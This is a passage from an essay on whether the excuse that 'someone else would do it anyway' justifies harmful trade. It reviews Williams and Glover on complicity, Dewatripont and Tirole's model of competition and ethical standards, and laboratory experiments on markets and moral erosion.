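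Williams thought utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would find it obvious that George should accept, and he disagreed. In his view, people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. If George refuses and his rival speeds up the research, the rival acts on his own intentions, and George hasn't made him do it. Williams also argued from integrity. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it because someone else's plans have changed the utilitarian calculation.

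Glover replied that this can mean keeping one's own hands clean in a way that leaves other people worse off. He thought we often admire a person's character and then wrongly assume that the act it led to must have been right.

His objection works against George because George's refusal would speed up the weapons research. When replacement is complete and exact, a drug company's refusal to sell leaves patients no worse off, so the objection fails. Complicity is the wrong of taking part in harm, and a getaway driver is guilty of it even if the gang had a second driver waiting. Anyone who gives complicity even slight weight therefore has a reason to refuse in the drug company's case.

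The profit counts in favor of selling. But if rivals replace all the sales, they also earn most of the profit and probably hire more staff. From an impartial point of view, the company's decision mainly determines whose shareholders get the money. That could matter if its owners needed the money more than its rivals' owners did, as Glover's poor scientist might need a salary more than other applicants, but this is seldom true of large companies.

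The appeal to integrity is less convincing for a company than for George. Shareholders change, and few companies have commitments in the sense Williams meant, although their chemists and directors may. Complicity doesn't require such commitments, so it is the better objection to a corporate seller.

### "Better us than them"

George's older colleague has a stronger argument than the replacement excuse. He is alarmed by the other candidate's zeal and wants George in the job to slow the research down. A firm makes the same argument when it says it should take part in a harmful trade because it would displace a worse firm.

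The argument that a firm reduces harm by taking part assumes its presence makes a difference, whereas the excuse that someone else will do it assumes it makes none. If the firm really does reduce harm, it has a reason to stay even when the business barely pays, not just permission to profit. A firm that would leave as soon as margins fell may still be doing some good, but it probably isn't taking part for that reason.

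The argument works only if the firm's sales displace its rivals' sales. A careful firm's sales reduce total harm only under the same condition that makes a withdrawal backfire, which is that the rivals' product is worse by a factor greater than one divided by the displacement rate. A firm that is only slightly better than its rivals therefore needs almost complete displacement. George would completely displace the other man because the laboratory has only one post. If the laboratory would hire them both, even slow work by George would add to the research.

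The firm must also keep behaving better than its rivals. Glover imagined a scientist who takes the weapons job and works as slowly as he can without being dismissed. He warned that constant pretence is hard to confine to one part of life and that the self-disgust it brings may wear down the scientist's morals generally. For a company, being careful also costs money, and after a few bad years it may behave much like the firms it meant to displace.

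A firm that considers itself better than its rivals may be wrong. McEvoy, in *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*, disputes the claim that Western arms suppliers are better than competitors in China, Russia or Iran, and argues that political economy consistently determines how suppliers behave. The firm's own belief that it is better is weak evidence. The firm would need to point to sales it refused that rivals made, or to safeguards that rivals lack.

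Finally, the firm must not add much to the total supply or speed up the trade. A respected company may attract customers who would have avoided its rivals. If a painkiller half as harmful as the others took over the whole market, but its maker's reputation doubled the number of patients taking such drugs, total harm would be unchanged. A careful firm's entry may also prompt rivals that are still developing the product to launch sooner. If they launch two years early, patients are exposed to the worse drug for two extra years, and the firm's safer version has to offset that harm before it does any net good.

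## When theory predicts that competition lowers standards

The erosion claim implies that a firm that joins a harmful trade to displace worse rivals won't stay better than them for long. Dewatripont and Tirole checked that claim's logic with a mathematical model. They found that under fairly ordinary conditions, the intensity of competition doesn't affect how ethically a firm behaves, which they call the irrelevance result. They also used the model to show when this result fails.

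### Price and conduct

Suppose a town has 1,000 patients with chronic pain and a few private clinics that can prescribe opioids. Each clinic chooses a fee, *p*, and a level of strictness, *a*, which is how carefully its doctors screen out people the drugs would harm. The social benefit per patient, *W*(*a*), rises with strictness, though by less with each further step. The cost of treating a patient, *c*(*a*), may rise too. Patients who want quick relief dislike strictness, and *f*(*a*) is the fee cut that would just make up for it. Fees and strictness therefore affect which clinic patients choose only through the net price, *p* + *f*(*a*).

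The clinic's owner wants profit but also cares about patients, and would give up *k* dollars of profit for one more unit of social benefit. With *q* patients, the owner maximises [*p* − *c*(*a*)]*q* + *k* × (total social benefit).

Now let the clinic become slightly stricter and cut its fee by just enough to keep its net price the same. No patient has a reason to move, so patient numbers stay the same at this clinic and at every other. For each patient, the owner gains *kW*′(*a*), where the prime mark means the change caused by one small extra step of strictness. The clinic pays *c*′(*a*) in extra costs and gives up *f*′(*a*) in fees. It keeps tightening until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens where

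*kW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *f*′(*a*).

The number of patients multiplies both sides of the equation, so it cancels. The equation also doesn't include how many rivals the clinic has or how readily patients switch. A monopolist and a clinic with nineteen rivals will therefore choose the same strictness if their owners have the same *k* and they face the same costs and kind of patients.

### Why the effects of competition cancel out

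Suppose *kW*′(*a*) = 6/(1 + *a*), strictness costs the clinic nothing to provide (*c*′ = 0), and each extra point of strictness puts patients off as much as an extra dollar on the fee (*f*′ = 1). The condition becomes 6/(1 + *a*) = 1, so *a* = 5.

Scruples lose a firm more business when it has more rivals, but competition also pushes down fees, so the lost business is worth less. Suppose two identical clinics treat 500 patients each, and a clinic loses 100 patients for every dollar it adds to its fee or every point it adds to its strictness. Raising the fee by a dollar brings in $500 but loses the markup, the fee minus the cost, on 100 patients, so the markup settles at $5. Adding a point of strictness at the same fee would therefore cost the clinic $500, or $1 for each of its 500 patients.

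With five clinics, each treats 200 patients and the markup settles at $2. An extra point of strictness now drives away half of a clinic's patients instead of a fifth, but the lost business is worth only $200, which is still $1 for each of its original 200 patients.

The result still holds if clinics tacitly collude, if patients have to search for a clinic, or if patients have only some fixed chance of learning how strict a clinic is. It also holds whether the owner cares about all the town's patients or only the clinic's own, because the step that decides strictness leaves rivals' patient numbers unchanged.

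Strictness does depend on how much the people involved care. If staff accept lower pay to work at a stricter clinic, strictness costs less and the clinic chooses more of it. Strictness also depends on how managers are paid, because a manager who receives a larger share of the profit behaves like someone with a smaller *k*. Doubling the manager's share would halve *k*, which in the example lowers strictness from 5 to 2. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that, before weakening competition, governments worried about ethics should look at how firms are governed and how much of their conduct the public can see.

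The derivation depends on three assumptions: the firm is consequentialist, it can adjust its price, and the cost of ethical conduct grows in proportion to output. The model also omits any fear the firm might have that a scandal will end its future profits.

### Fixed prices

Suppose an insurer sets the fee so that every clinic earns a markup of $10 per patient. A clinic can no longer cut its fee to make up for being strict. With two clinics, an extra point of strictness drives away 100 patients, a loss of $1,000. The owner values that point at $6/(1 + *a*) for each of 500 patients, which equals the loss at *a* = 2. With more clinics, the loss is still $1,000, but each owner has fewer patients to protect.

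| Clinics | Markup when clinics set fees | Strictness when clinics set fees | Strictness at a fixed $10 markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | $3.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | $2.00 | 5 | 0.2 |

In general, a fixed price changes the condition to *kW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *sn*(*p* − *c*)*f*′(*a*), where *n* is the number of firms and *s* is the share of all buyers that a firm loses by raising its net price by $1. Here *s* is 0.1, so *s* times the $10 markup is 1. When firms set their own prices, the multiplier *sn*(*p* − *c*) settles at 1, so the last term is just *f*′(*a*).

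A generous fee lowers standards in this model because it makes each patient more profitable to attract. Two clinics would return to a strictness of 5 if the insurer cut the markup to $5, but five clinics would do so only if it cut the markup to $2. This complicates Shleifer's argument that owners behave less ethically when their incomes fall. In an earlier version of the model, presented in *Incentives and Ethics* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2019), a lower fee makes a doctor poorer, which encourages laxity, but also reduces the reward for pandering to patients. Either effect could be larger.

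Free digital services also have a fixed price. A search engine or social network earns far more from each additional user's advertising and data than it spends to serve that user, so its most profitable price would be below zero. But a company that paid people to use its service would attract automated accounts collecting the money, so the price stays at zero. Rivals must then compete through the service itself. If users click past privacy notices or don't realize what an app reveals about their friends, the model predicts that more competition will weaken privacy.

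Advertising a drug directly to patients can make matters worse. Some patients don't know that an opioid is available, so they don't look for a lenient doctor, and a doctor who can identify them has no commercial reason to be lenient with them. Advertising leads these patients to shop around. The 2019 version therefore recommends banning direct advertising to consumers for products that harm their buyers or other people, but acknowledges that the model ignores advertising's benefits, such as telling patients that a treatment exists.

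When prices are fixed, competition raises standards if buyers value ethical conduct. Suppose a city sets taxi fares and passengers prefer electric cars. A firm can't attract them with a lower fare, so it buys electric cars. It has more reason to do so when passengers can easily choose another firm. In the equation, *f*′ is now negative, and a larger multiplier raises standards instead of lowering them.

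### Firms that must cover their costs

Even when the law leaves prices free, the break-even constraint can stop a careful firm from cutting its price far enough.

Now consider the case where the two clinics again set their own fees, but one owner has a *k* of 6 and the other a *k* of 3. (The social benefit per patient is the natural logarithm of 1 + *a*, which gives the 6/(1 + *a*) used above.) The clinics choose strictness levels of 5 and 2, respectively. The stricter clinic treats 608 of the 1,000 patients because its fee is $4.08 lower. Of that difference, $3 makes up for its extra strictness, and the other $1.08 attracts patients whom the owner would rather not leave to the lax clinic. The 2019 version shows that the more ethical of two firms has the larger market share when firms set their own prices and the smaller share when prices are fixed. With more than two firms, the result when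 they set their own prices also depends on how many of them are lax.

The strict clinic can afford this because its markup is still $1.92. But markups shrink as patients become more willing to switch. Once competition is intense enough that two identical clinics would charge less than $3.08 above cost, the strict clinic would want to charge less than its own costs. It can't do that for long, so it has to relax its screening to keep patients from going to its rival. When identical clinics would charge $1 above cost, its strictness falls to about 3.2. When they would charge 10 cents above cost, it falls to about 2.1, barely above the lax clinic's 2.

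Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the ethical bottom, where the bottom is the standard of the least ethical supplier. Non-profits are especially vulnerable because they already price at cost. If the town had only non-profit clinics, in the model they would choose the strictness that is best for society. Under intense competition, the entry of a single profit-seeking clinic would lower all their standards close to its own, and some evidence from American hospitals is consistent with this. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore suggest keeping non-profits and profit-seeking firms in separate markets where buyers want the less ethical version.

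Competition need not drive standards to zero, since the least ethical owner may still care a little, and staff or investors may accept less money for better conduct. It also lowers standards only if firms differ. Two identical clinics with a strictness of 5 would both stay at 5 however fierce the competition, because neither has a laxer rival to undercut it.

Buyers who value ethics don't remove this constraint. Ponthière and Stevens give an example with two firms whose customers will pay for better conduct. One firm's owners don't care about ethics, and it chooses a standard of 1 only to please customers. The other firm's owners do care, and would like to choose 1.75. Below a certain markup, their firm can't cover the cost of that standard, and as competition intensifies further its standard falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. The owners' values gradually stop affecting the firm's conduct,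 which leaves only the standard of 1 that the customers' values support.

### Buyers who see only the industry

The theories discussed so far assume that buyers know something about each firm's conduct. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, consider buyers who know only how an industry behaves on average. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal and BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where one company's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole industry. When buyers can't tell companies apart, they may dismiss one company's claim to behave better as greenwashing.

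If one of *n* firms improves its conduct by one point, the industry average rises by only 1/*n* of a point. The firm's condition becomes *kW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *f*′/*n*, with *f*′ measured at the industry average. Good conduct is now a public good, because the firm pays the full cost of its own improvement while every firm in the industry benefits from buyers' greater willingness to pay.

Baland and Ferroni work this out for an industry in which firms choose quantities, as in the Cournot model. Ethical conduct costs *a*²/2 per unit of output, and its social benefit is again the logarithm of 1 + *a*. If buyers will pay one dollar more for each point of average conduct, each firm chooses the *a* that satisfies *a* − 1/*n* = *k*/(1 + *a*). With *k* = 2, a single firm chooses 1.73, each of two firms chooses 1.35, and each of ten chooses 1.07. As more firms enter, the influence of buyers' values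 shrinks toward zero but that of owners' values remains, so the standard never falls below 1, the level these owners would choose if buyers didn't care at all.

Secrecy about each firm's conduct lowers standards when buyers would pay to raise them, but protects standards when buyers prefer less ethical conduct. If patients knew only how strict the town's clinics were on average, a clinic would attract few extra patients by being lax, and its owner would lose few by being stricter. In the earlier clinic example, strictness would then be 5 with one clinic and 11 with two.

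Where buyers value good conduct, a credible label such as fair trade can raise standards by showing them which firm deserves the extra money. A cartel alone does not help, since customers still can't tell its members apart. Overlapping ownership can raise standards by giving each firm a stake in its rivals' gains. If each of ten firms gave those gains half the weight of its own, the standard in the example would be 1.39 instead of 1.07.

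### When the firm's size matters

The irrelevance result can also fail when ethical conduct has a lump-sum cost. Suppose each point of strictness requires equipment that costs a clinic $500 however many patients it treats. With two clinics, each point adds $1 per patient, and strictness falls from 5 to 2. With five clinics, each point adds $2.50, and strictness falls to about 0.7. More competition lowers standards, even though clinics can set their own fees, because each clinic has fewer patients to spread the cost over.

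Size has the opposite effect on owners who follow rules. A consequentialist owner cares twice as much about laxity that affects twice as many patients. An owner who thinks careless prescribing is wrong in itself may object to it equally strongly at any scale, but the profit from it still grows with the number of patients. The condition for such an owner is *kW*′(*a*) = *q*[*c*′(*a*) + *f*′(*a*)], so the owner of a larger clinic is more tempted to be lax.

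More competition can therefore make rule-followers stricter or laxer. Suppose that at strictness *a*, a clinic's owner would give up 3,000/(1 + *a*) dollars for the next point of strictness, however many patients the clinic has. In a town with two clinics of 500 patients each, the owner chooses 5. If new clinics enter and each ends up with 200 patients, the owner is less tempted to be lax, and strictness rises to 14. If the authorities instead break up a cartel, and lower fees bring in new patients so that each clinic treats 600, strictness falls to 4. If patients only become more willing to switch between the same two clinics, strictness stays at 5.

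Dewatripont and Tirole also consider owners who follow Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only as they could want everyone to act. If such owners are alike and every patient goes to one of their clinics, they choose what is best for society however strong the competition is.

### How one firm's standard affects another's

When prices are fixed and buyers prefer lax firms, a firm has more reason to behave well if its rivals do. If one clinic becomes stricter, some of its patients move to the clinic next door. That clinic now has more patients to protect, but raising its own strictness by another point would still drive away only 100 of them. Its owner may also worry less about losing patients, since those who leave will go to a careful doctor. If the first clinic becomes laxer instead, the second has less reason to be strict.

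Because each firm's choice reinforces the other's, an industry can have more than one stable norm. Suppose two clinics each earn a fixed markup of $10 per patient and can be either strict or lax. All 1,000 patients go to the laxer clinic, or split evenly if the two have the same standard. If both are strict, each earns $5,000. A clinic that turned lax would earn another $5,000, but all the patients would get worse care. An owner who values the difference in care at $6 per patient would count that as a $6,000 loss and stay strict. If both clinics are lax, the same owner stays lax, because turning strict would lose the clinic its $5,000 and every patient would still get lax care from its rival.

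In the lax town, the replaceability claim is exactly true for each clinic, but both owners would prefer the strict norm. If an inspector forced them to adopt it for a year, neither would want to abandon it afterwards. With a third clinic, the strict norm would not last, because each clinic would earn $3,333 and any one of them could gain $6,667 by turning lax, more than the $6,000 at which its owner values the harm.

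Dewatripont and Tirole think something similar happened in the American opioid market, where Purdue Pharma's conduct influenced other companies. But companies with no ethical concerns would also copy profitable sales methods, so the spread of these methods is weak evidence for this explanation. When firms can set their own prices and cover their costs, the model has only one outcome for each firm, whatever its rivals do.

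### Markets where caring makes no difference

An earlier finding seems to contradict the irrelevance result. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) showed that people who care about others can behave exactly as if they were selfish when they trade in competitive markets. This happens when a person's ranking of the things they might consume themselves doesn't depend on what other people have.

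Suppose a shopper pities families who can't afford bread. In a competitive market, she expects that buying less bread herself would change neither the price nor how much bread other families get. So she buys as much as a selfish shopper with the same tastes and income, and nobody could detect her concern from her purchases. She might still gladly vote for a tax to help those families.

Joel Sobel, one of the paper's authors, reached a similar conclusion about large auctions in which anonymous buyers and sellers name their prices. His argument assumes that people would rather make a worthwhile trade themselves than let someone else make it, which is close to the reasoning behind the replacement excuse.

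In these models, people's values have no effect on market outcomes. Values do matter in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, but the intensity of competition has no effect. The results differ because the shopper can affect others only through prices and quantities, over which she has almost no influence, while a clinic also decides how to treat its patients. That decision affects the patients even if the clinic's rivals would gladly have treated all of them. The older results are therefore more relevant to whether a firm should sell a product at all than to how safe it should make the product.

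They also have limits. A careful consequentialist wouldn't ignore the small price effects that Kaufmann and colleagues described. Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that firms maximise profit, so their model has no corporate restraint for competition to erode. They acknowledge that this assumption is harder to defend when owners care about other people. For instance, a group of small shareholders who envied a large one might vote to give up profit.

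### What the critics leave standing

Ponthière and Stevens accept the mathematics of the irrelevance result but doubt that it does much to support the case for markets. One of their objections is that people may not act on their values when they shop. They cite a German study in which a substantial minority of people said they were concerned about farm animals' welfare but would not pay more for products that improved it.

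In their version of the model, buyers act on only a fraction β of their concern, so the condition becomes *kW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + β*f*′(*a*). If β were one half, a firm in Baland and Ferroni's example would choose 1.35 instead of 1.73. Two firms whose conduct buyers can't tell apart would have the same effect, but with β fixed, a third or tenth firm would not lower the standard further. This objection concerns how well markets transmit people's values, regardless of the number of firms. It supports the erosion claim only if β falls as competition grows, as it might if buyers find it harder to keep track of more firms.

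Ponthière and Stevens also argue that a standard can be unaffected by competition and still be too low. Clinics that choose a strictness of 5 in every kind of market may all be harming patients if the right level is 10. Judging the market's standard requires a view of what the standard should be and who should set it. Baumol thought that society should decide, and he called the idea of firms pursuing society's objectives by themselves "a rather frightening proposition". He thought a responsible company helped to design good rules and didn't lobby against them.

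Their most damaging objection to the view that competition doesn't erode standards is the break-even constraint. They think that because of it, the irrelevance result has little bearing on real economies. Their example shows that the constraint can matter, but not how often it does. That depends on how much firms in the same industry differ in their ethics and how thin their margins are. Even fierce competition may leave standards unchanged if the differences are small, but a firm that cares far more than its rivals may be unable to afford its standards long before the industry looks perfectly competitive.

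## Laboratory experiments on markets, replaceability and moral choices

Dewatripont and Tirole's model assumes that trading doesn't change people's values, and it leaves open how people react to knowing that someone else will do the harm anyway. Economists have studied both issues in the laboratory. They offer volunteers real money for choices that harm a third party, then change one feature of the situation and see whether more people take the money.

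### Ten euros or a mouse

In the best-known of these experiments, Falk and Szech (2013, *Morals and Markets*) had participants choose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus animals from other research and would normally have died, but the researchers bought and looked after any mouse that a participant spared. In the market version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9 percent of people would let the mouse die for €10 when they decided alone, compared with 75.9 percent in the market. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports 72.2 percent (26 of 36 sellers) for the two-person market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral values.

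They also saw prices fall when several buyers and sellers traded together, and took this as further evidence of moral erosion. Sutter and colleagues (2020) showed that prices can fall without it, because sellers who were willing to trade from the start may undercut one another, as they would with any other good. The number of harmful trades is a better measure, because it rises only if people make deals they would otherwise have refused.

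Another problem with the main comparison was that people in the market had more chances to be counted as willing. People who decided alone did so once, while those in the market bargained over ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted a seller as willing if he or she accepted €10 or less in any of them. Bartling and colleagues separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs with a partner, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some bargained with the partner, and others decided alone how much they would need to receive. In each group, some did this once and others ten times. The table gives the share of people who would accept 10 francs or less.

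| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition accounted for nearly all of the gap Falk and Szech found between individual and market decisions. Comparing one solitary decision with ten rounds of bargaining reproduced the gap. But the market made no difference when both settings had one round, and when both had ten, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

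Some of that is due to the counting rule, since ten rounds give people ten chances to lapse. Counting each person's median price instead of their lowest, about 57 percent were willing in both ten-round versions, still well above 41 percent. Most people who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once. Of these people, 42 percent were willing to take 10 francs or less at their most scrupulous, and almost 90 percent were at their least scrupulous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that this may be moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed as permission for a later bad one. This pattern gives little reassurance about companies, because they decide again every quarter whether to keep selling a product.

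It doesn't show that markets are harmless either, as Bartling and colleagues acknowledge. Ziegler and colleagues also gave people the same number of rounds alone and in a market, this time with five buyers and five sellers who could each trade once. A trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to charity. In the first round, 62 percent of traders cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 49 percent of people deciding alone. Over four rounds, 89 percent of traders did so at least once, compared with 59 percent of people deciding alone. The first-round gap could be due to chance, but the four-round gap is too large for that. It therefore remains unsettled whether trading by itself makes people behave worse.

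Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) tested whether harmful goods drive out harmless ones when sellers offer both. According to Ziegler and colleagues, both kinds of product continued to sell. Swiss consumers chose the harmless product 14 percentage points less often in the market than when deciding individually, though the difference was not significant in every analysis. The drop was slightly larger among Chinese consumers. The harmless product's survival is some evidence against Baumol's prediction that competition eliminates virtuous behavior, at least where buyers can see which product does harm and some will pay to avoid it.

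None of this tests the replaceability claim. In the two-person markets, either trader could save the mouse or fund the surgery by refusing to trade, because no one else could take their place.

### When one refusal isn't enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) put people into groups of eight. Each person chose between taking money and sparing eight mice, and all the mice died if even one person took the money. More people took the money than when each decided alone about a single mouse.

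One person's refusal achieves little in such a group, because the eight mice are saved only if all eight people refuse. Suppose each of the other seven refuses with a probability of 54 percent, roughly the share who refused in Falk and Szech's solitary version. All seven then refuse about 1.3 percent of the time, so a person who turns down the money saves about a tenth of a mouse on average. Someone who would give up €10 to save a whole mouse might reasonably not give it up for a tenth of one. The extra selfish choices may therefore come from people who care as much as before but expect their refusal to do less good.

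In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) looked for cases where people could use the excuse that someone else would make the deal anyway, but don't. They varied whether a competitor could make a deal that a participant turned down. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use this excuse where there was a shared social norm that the selfish choice was immoral. Where there was no such norm, they were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could step in. The published version concludes only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. This caution is sensible, because failing to find an effect in a few experiments doesn't show that there is none.

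If they are right, the excuse should be weakest for conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as contract killing, and strongest in new or disputed trades, where norms are unclear. But Ziegler and colleagues found that even a clear norm can have little effect.

### A market where anyone can serve everyone

In the main experiment, five buyers and five sellers in Amsterdam traded an imaginary good for real money. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The buyer and seller had €3.80 to share in each of the first trades, but this gain shrank as more units changed hands, to €0.20 for the last units. The gain depended on how many units the whole group had traded, so everyone still in the market faced the same costs and values.

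The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, each person could trade one unit. In the second, the market was three times as large and each person could trade up to three units. A seller who refused to trade therefore removed a fifth of the possible trades, and no rival could replace them. In the third, the market stayed the same size as in the second but had no individual limit, so any buyer or seller could make all 15 trades. One person's refusal then prevented no trades as long as someone else was willing to make them.

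| Limit per person | Maximum trades in the market | Share of possible trades made | Share of people who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 units | 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 15 | 99% | 83% |

Without the limit, people traded almost exactly as if they cared nothing about the vaccines. The last fifth of the trades cancelled €4.50 of donations and earned the traders 60 cents in total. When the same people decided alone, only 9 percent would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

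The figures in the last column overstate the difference. With a limit of one unit, only one buyer and one seller can still trade by the time the market reaches its fifth unit, so most people cannot try. The share of possible trades made is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 78 to 99 percent. That is a large change given that the number of rivals, the costs and the potential profits were the same, and the only difference was whether other people could make the trades that someone refused.

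### Changed norms or weaker compliance

Harmful conduct can spread because norms change and people come to think it is acceptable, or because compliance weakens and people do it even though they still think it is wrong. Sales figures look the same in both cases, so Ziegler and colleagues measured norms separately. At the end of the session, they asked participants how appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation for €1. Participants earned a bonus if they picked the session's most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared view and not just their own.

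On average, people rated the choice as somewhat inappropriate at best. They judged it a little less harshly in a market than when someone decided alone, so trading may have loosened the norm slightly. But ratings were no more lenient in the market without limits, where nearly every possible trade went ahead, than in the markets with limits. Replaceability weakened people's compliance with the norm without detectably changing the norm itself. The outcome upset some participants, and one wrote that the selfishness had almost made them cry.

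The researchers also asked people, before and after trading, how much money they would need to cancel a donation on their own. After the two larger markets, the amount had fallen by about 20 cents per €1.50 donation, so people's values may have shifted too. The drop was nearly the same with and without the limit, so replaceability doesn't explain it. People who had been in these markets also overestimated how selfish others were. Firms in an industry might make the same mistake, each taking its rivals' sales as proof that they don't care about the harm.

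If traders still hold the norm but follow it less, they may show restraint again once it makes a difference. Ziegler and colleagues expect traders who disapprove of their own market to support regulation. They suggest limiting how much each trader can sell, since one trader's refusal to sell then reduces total sales. A single quota for the whole market could have the opposite effect, because other traders can use whatever share a careful trader gives up.

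### Replacement or selection?

Selection could also explain why nearly all possible trades took place. People differ in how much they care about the harm, and with no limit on trades per person, one callous buyer and one callous seller could make all 15 trades while everyone else abstained. The market would then look entirely selfish even if nobody had reasoned that someone else would trade anyway.

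In the less scrupulous half, 94 percent of people tried to make even the least profitable trades, as did 72 percent in the more scrupulous half. If selection were the cause, only a few people should have tried. The researchers also formed groups from people whose concern for the vaccines was close to the median, and told the members this. These groups made 99.8 percent of the possible trades, even though they contained no especially callous traders.

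This result also bears on the moral argument. In these groups, the "someone else" in the replacement excuse was a person with similar scruples, rather than the less scrupulous rival people usually picture. Most of these rivals would have refused the final trades if their refusal had counted. Each person correctly predicted that others would trade, but the prediction was correct only because the others were predicting the same thing, as with the five drug-company boards.

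Ziegler and colleagues then tested whether these predictions affected behaviour. Before one of the later trades, they showed some participants an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make that trade, and showed others a session in which nobody had. The second group expected about half as many rivals to be active as the first group did. Among participants who had to move first, 70 percent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of the second.

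Expecting others to trade makes people more likely to trade, but the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway may not be the whole reason. People might also copy others, or feel foolish holding back alone. In separate sessions, people who expected more active rivals also traded more in the market with limits, where rivals could make up much less of what they refused. When the researchers asked people how likely it was that the next trade depended on them, the answers didn't predict who traded. Ziegler and colleagues think the question may have been too hard to answer while trading. The comparison between the markets with and without limits doesn't rely on these answers and remains the stronger evidence.

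Replacement pushed harmful trade in the experiment almost as high as it could go without selection. That left little for selection to add, so the result can't show that selection is weak in general. The rules also gave every trader the same costs and ended each market within minutes, whereas in a real industry careful firms may lose money for years before they close.

### Forty-five ways to test competition

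All these results depend on the researchers' choices of stakes, harm and rules. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much such choices matter. They invited research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They then ran 45 of the designs at the same time, randomly assigning 18,123 participants to them.

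On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect size was about −0.09, measured as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If donations typically varied by about 20 pence around the average (the standard deviation), an effect of this size would lower the average donation by less than 2 pence. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The gap in Falk and Szech's original experiment would be about 0.6 on this scale.

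Results varied across designs far more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs. Only four of the 45 experiments found clear evidence of harm by the researchers' strict standard, and one found clear evidence of a benefit. Huber and colleagues calculate that one new experiment of this kind could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31, so a single result is weak evidence about competition in general. The type of moral choice, the presence of a cash prize and whether cheating helped people win explained only about 6 percent of the variation.

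The average is also somewhat fragile. It was not clearly different from zero in the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between the two versions, and allowing for these differences shrinks the average toward zero, to about −0.07.

Competition had a much smaller effect than removing the trading limit, mainly because the experiments changed different things. Huber and colleagues describe three of the designs in detail. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the competitive version paid a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, the best of 25 players at a tedious task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. The third awarded symbolic medals, after which players could add to or reduce other people's earnings. In all three, people competed for money or status,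 but nobody could undo another person's good deed. In the second design, for example, the charity kept a player's 30 pence donation whatever the other 24 players did.

Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, kept the number of competitors the same and changed only whether a rival could make the trade that someone refused. Their result is therefore compatible with a small average effect of competition. It also comes from a single design, though with several follow-up experiments, and the wide variation among the 45 designs is a reason not to treat the 99 percent figure as typical.

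### Hearing the excuse and being replaceable

People often hear the replacement excuse when it isn't true. In a 2025 draft, *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann tested whether hearing it is enough to change behaviour. They asked about 2,400 people in Germany to choose between a flight and a train, ordinary and organic cotton shirts, and apples from New Zealand and Germany. They carried out one choice for a fifth of the participants. These participants received the price difference in cash if they had chosen the cheaper, more polluting option, or triggered a donation that cut carbon emissions if they had chosen the cleaner one.

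Before choosing, some participants read that someone else might take the flight if they didn't (the replacement excuse). Others read that their seat might stay empty, which the researchers call the waste excuse. Neither statement changed the stakes, because nobody else could cancel a participant's donation. The replacement excuse still increased the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points, and the waste excuse by 12.1.

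Holzmann's (2026) dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, includes a revised version of the study, with similar estimates for the flight of 6.7 and 12.4 points. But another group read only neutral facts, such as that tickets were still available and that other people faced the same decision. The waste excuse had a significantly larger effect than those facts, but the replacement excuse did not. People may already think of the replacement excuse once they know that others face the same choice, or it may not be very persuasive.

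Norms seemed to change here, unlike in Ziegler and colleagues' markets. People who had read either excuse rated the ordinary shirt and the New Zealand apples as more socially acceptable than did people who had read nothing. Reading the neutral facts also raised these ratings, so the excuses may not explain the whole increase. An excuse that circulates in an industry could still do lasting damage by changing what people regard as normal, even where rivals wouldn't cause the same harm if a company held back.

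Another experiment in the dissertation made people actually replaceable. A buyer could purchase up to two products, each of which paid the buyer €2 and cancelled a donation that would have offset 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The buyer was either alone or followed by a second person who could buy whatever was left. Adding the second person increased purchases by 0.68 products per market, but first buyers bought no more on average than lone buyers. More first buyers bought exactly one product and fewer bought two. Holzmann suggests that they thought it unfair to leave nothing for the next person.

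In this case, replacement increased the harm because the second buyers took up what the first had declined, but it did not make the first buyers any less restrained. An industry's total harm can therefore stay high even if the excuse persuades nobody. Holzmann also notes that in the experiments by Falk, Neuber and Szech, being less pivotal did not make people more selfish when they decided one after another. The excuse may work best when people act at the same time and can only guess what others will do. A seller who moves first and visibly takes the whole market may find it harder to use.

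### From participants to firms

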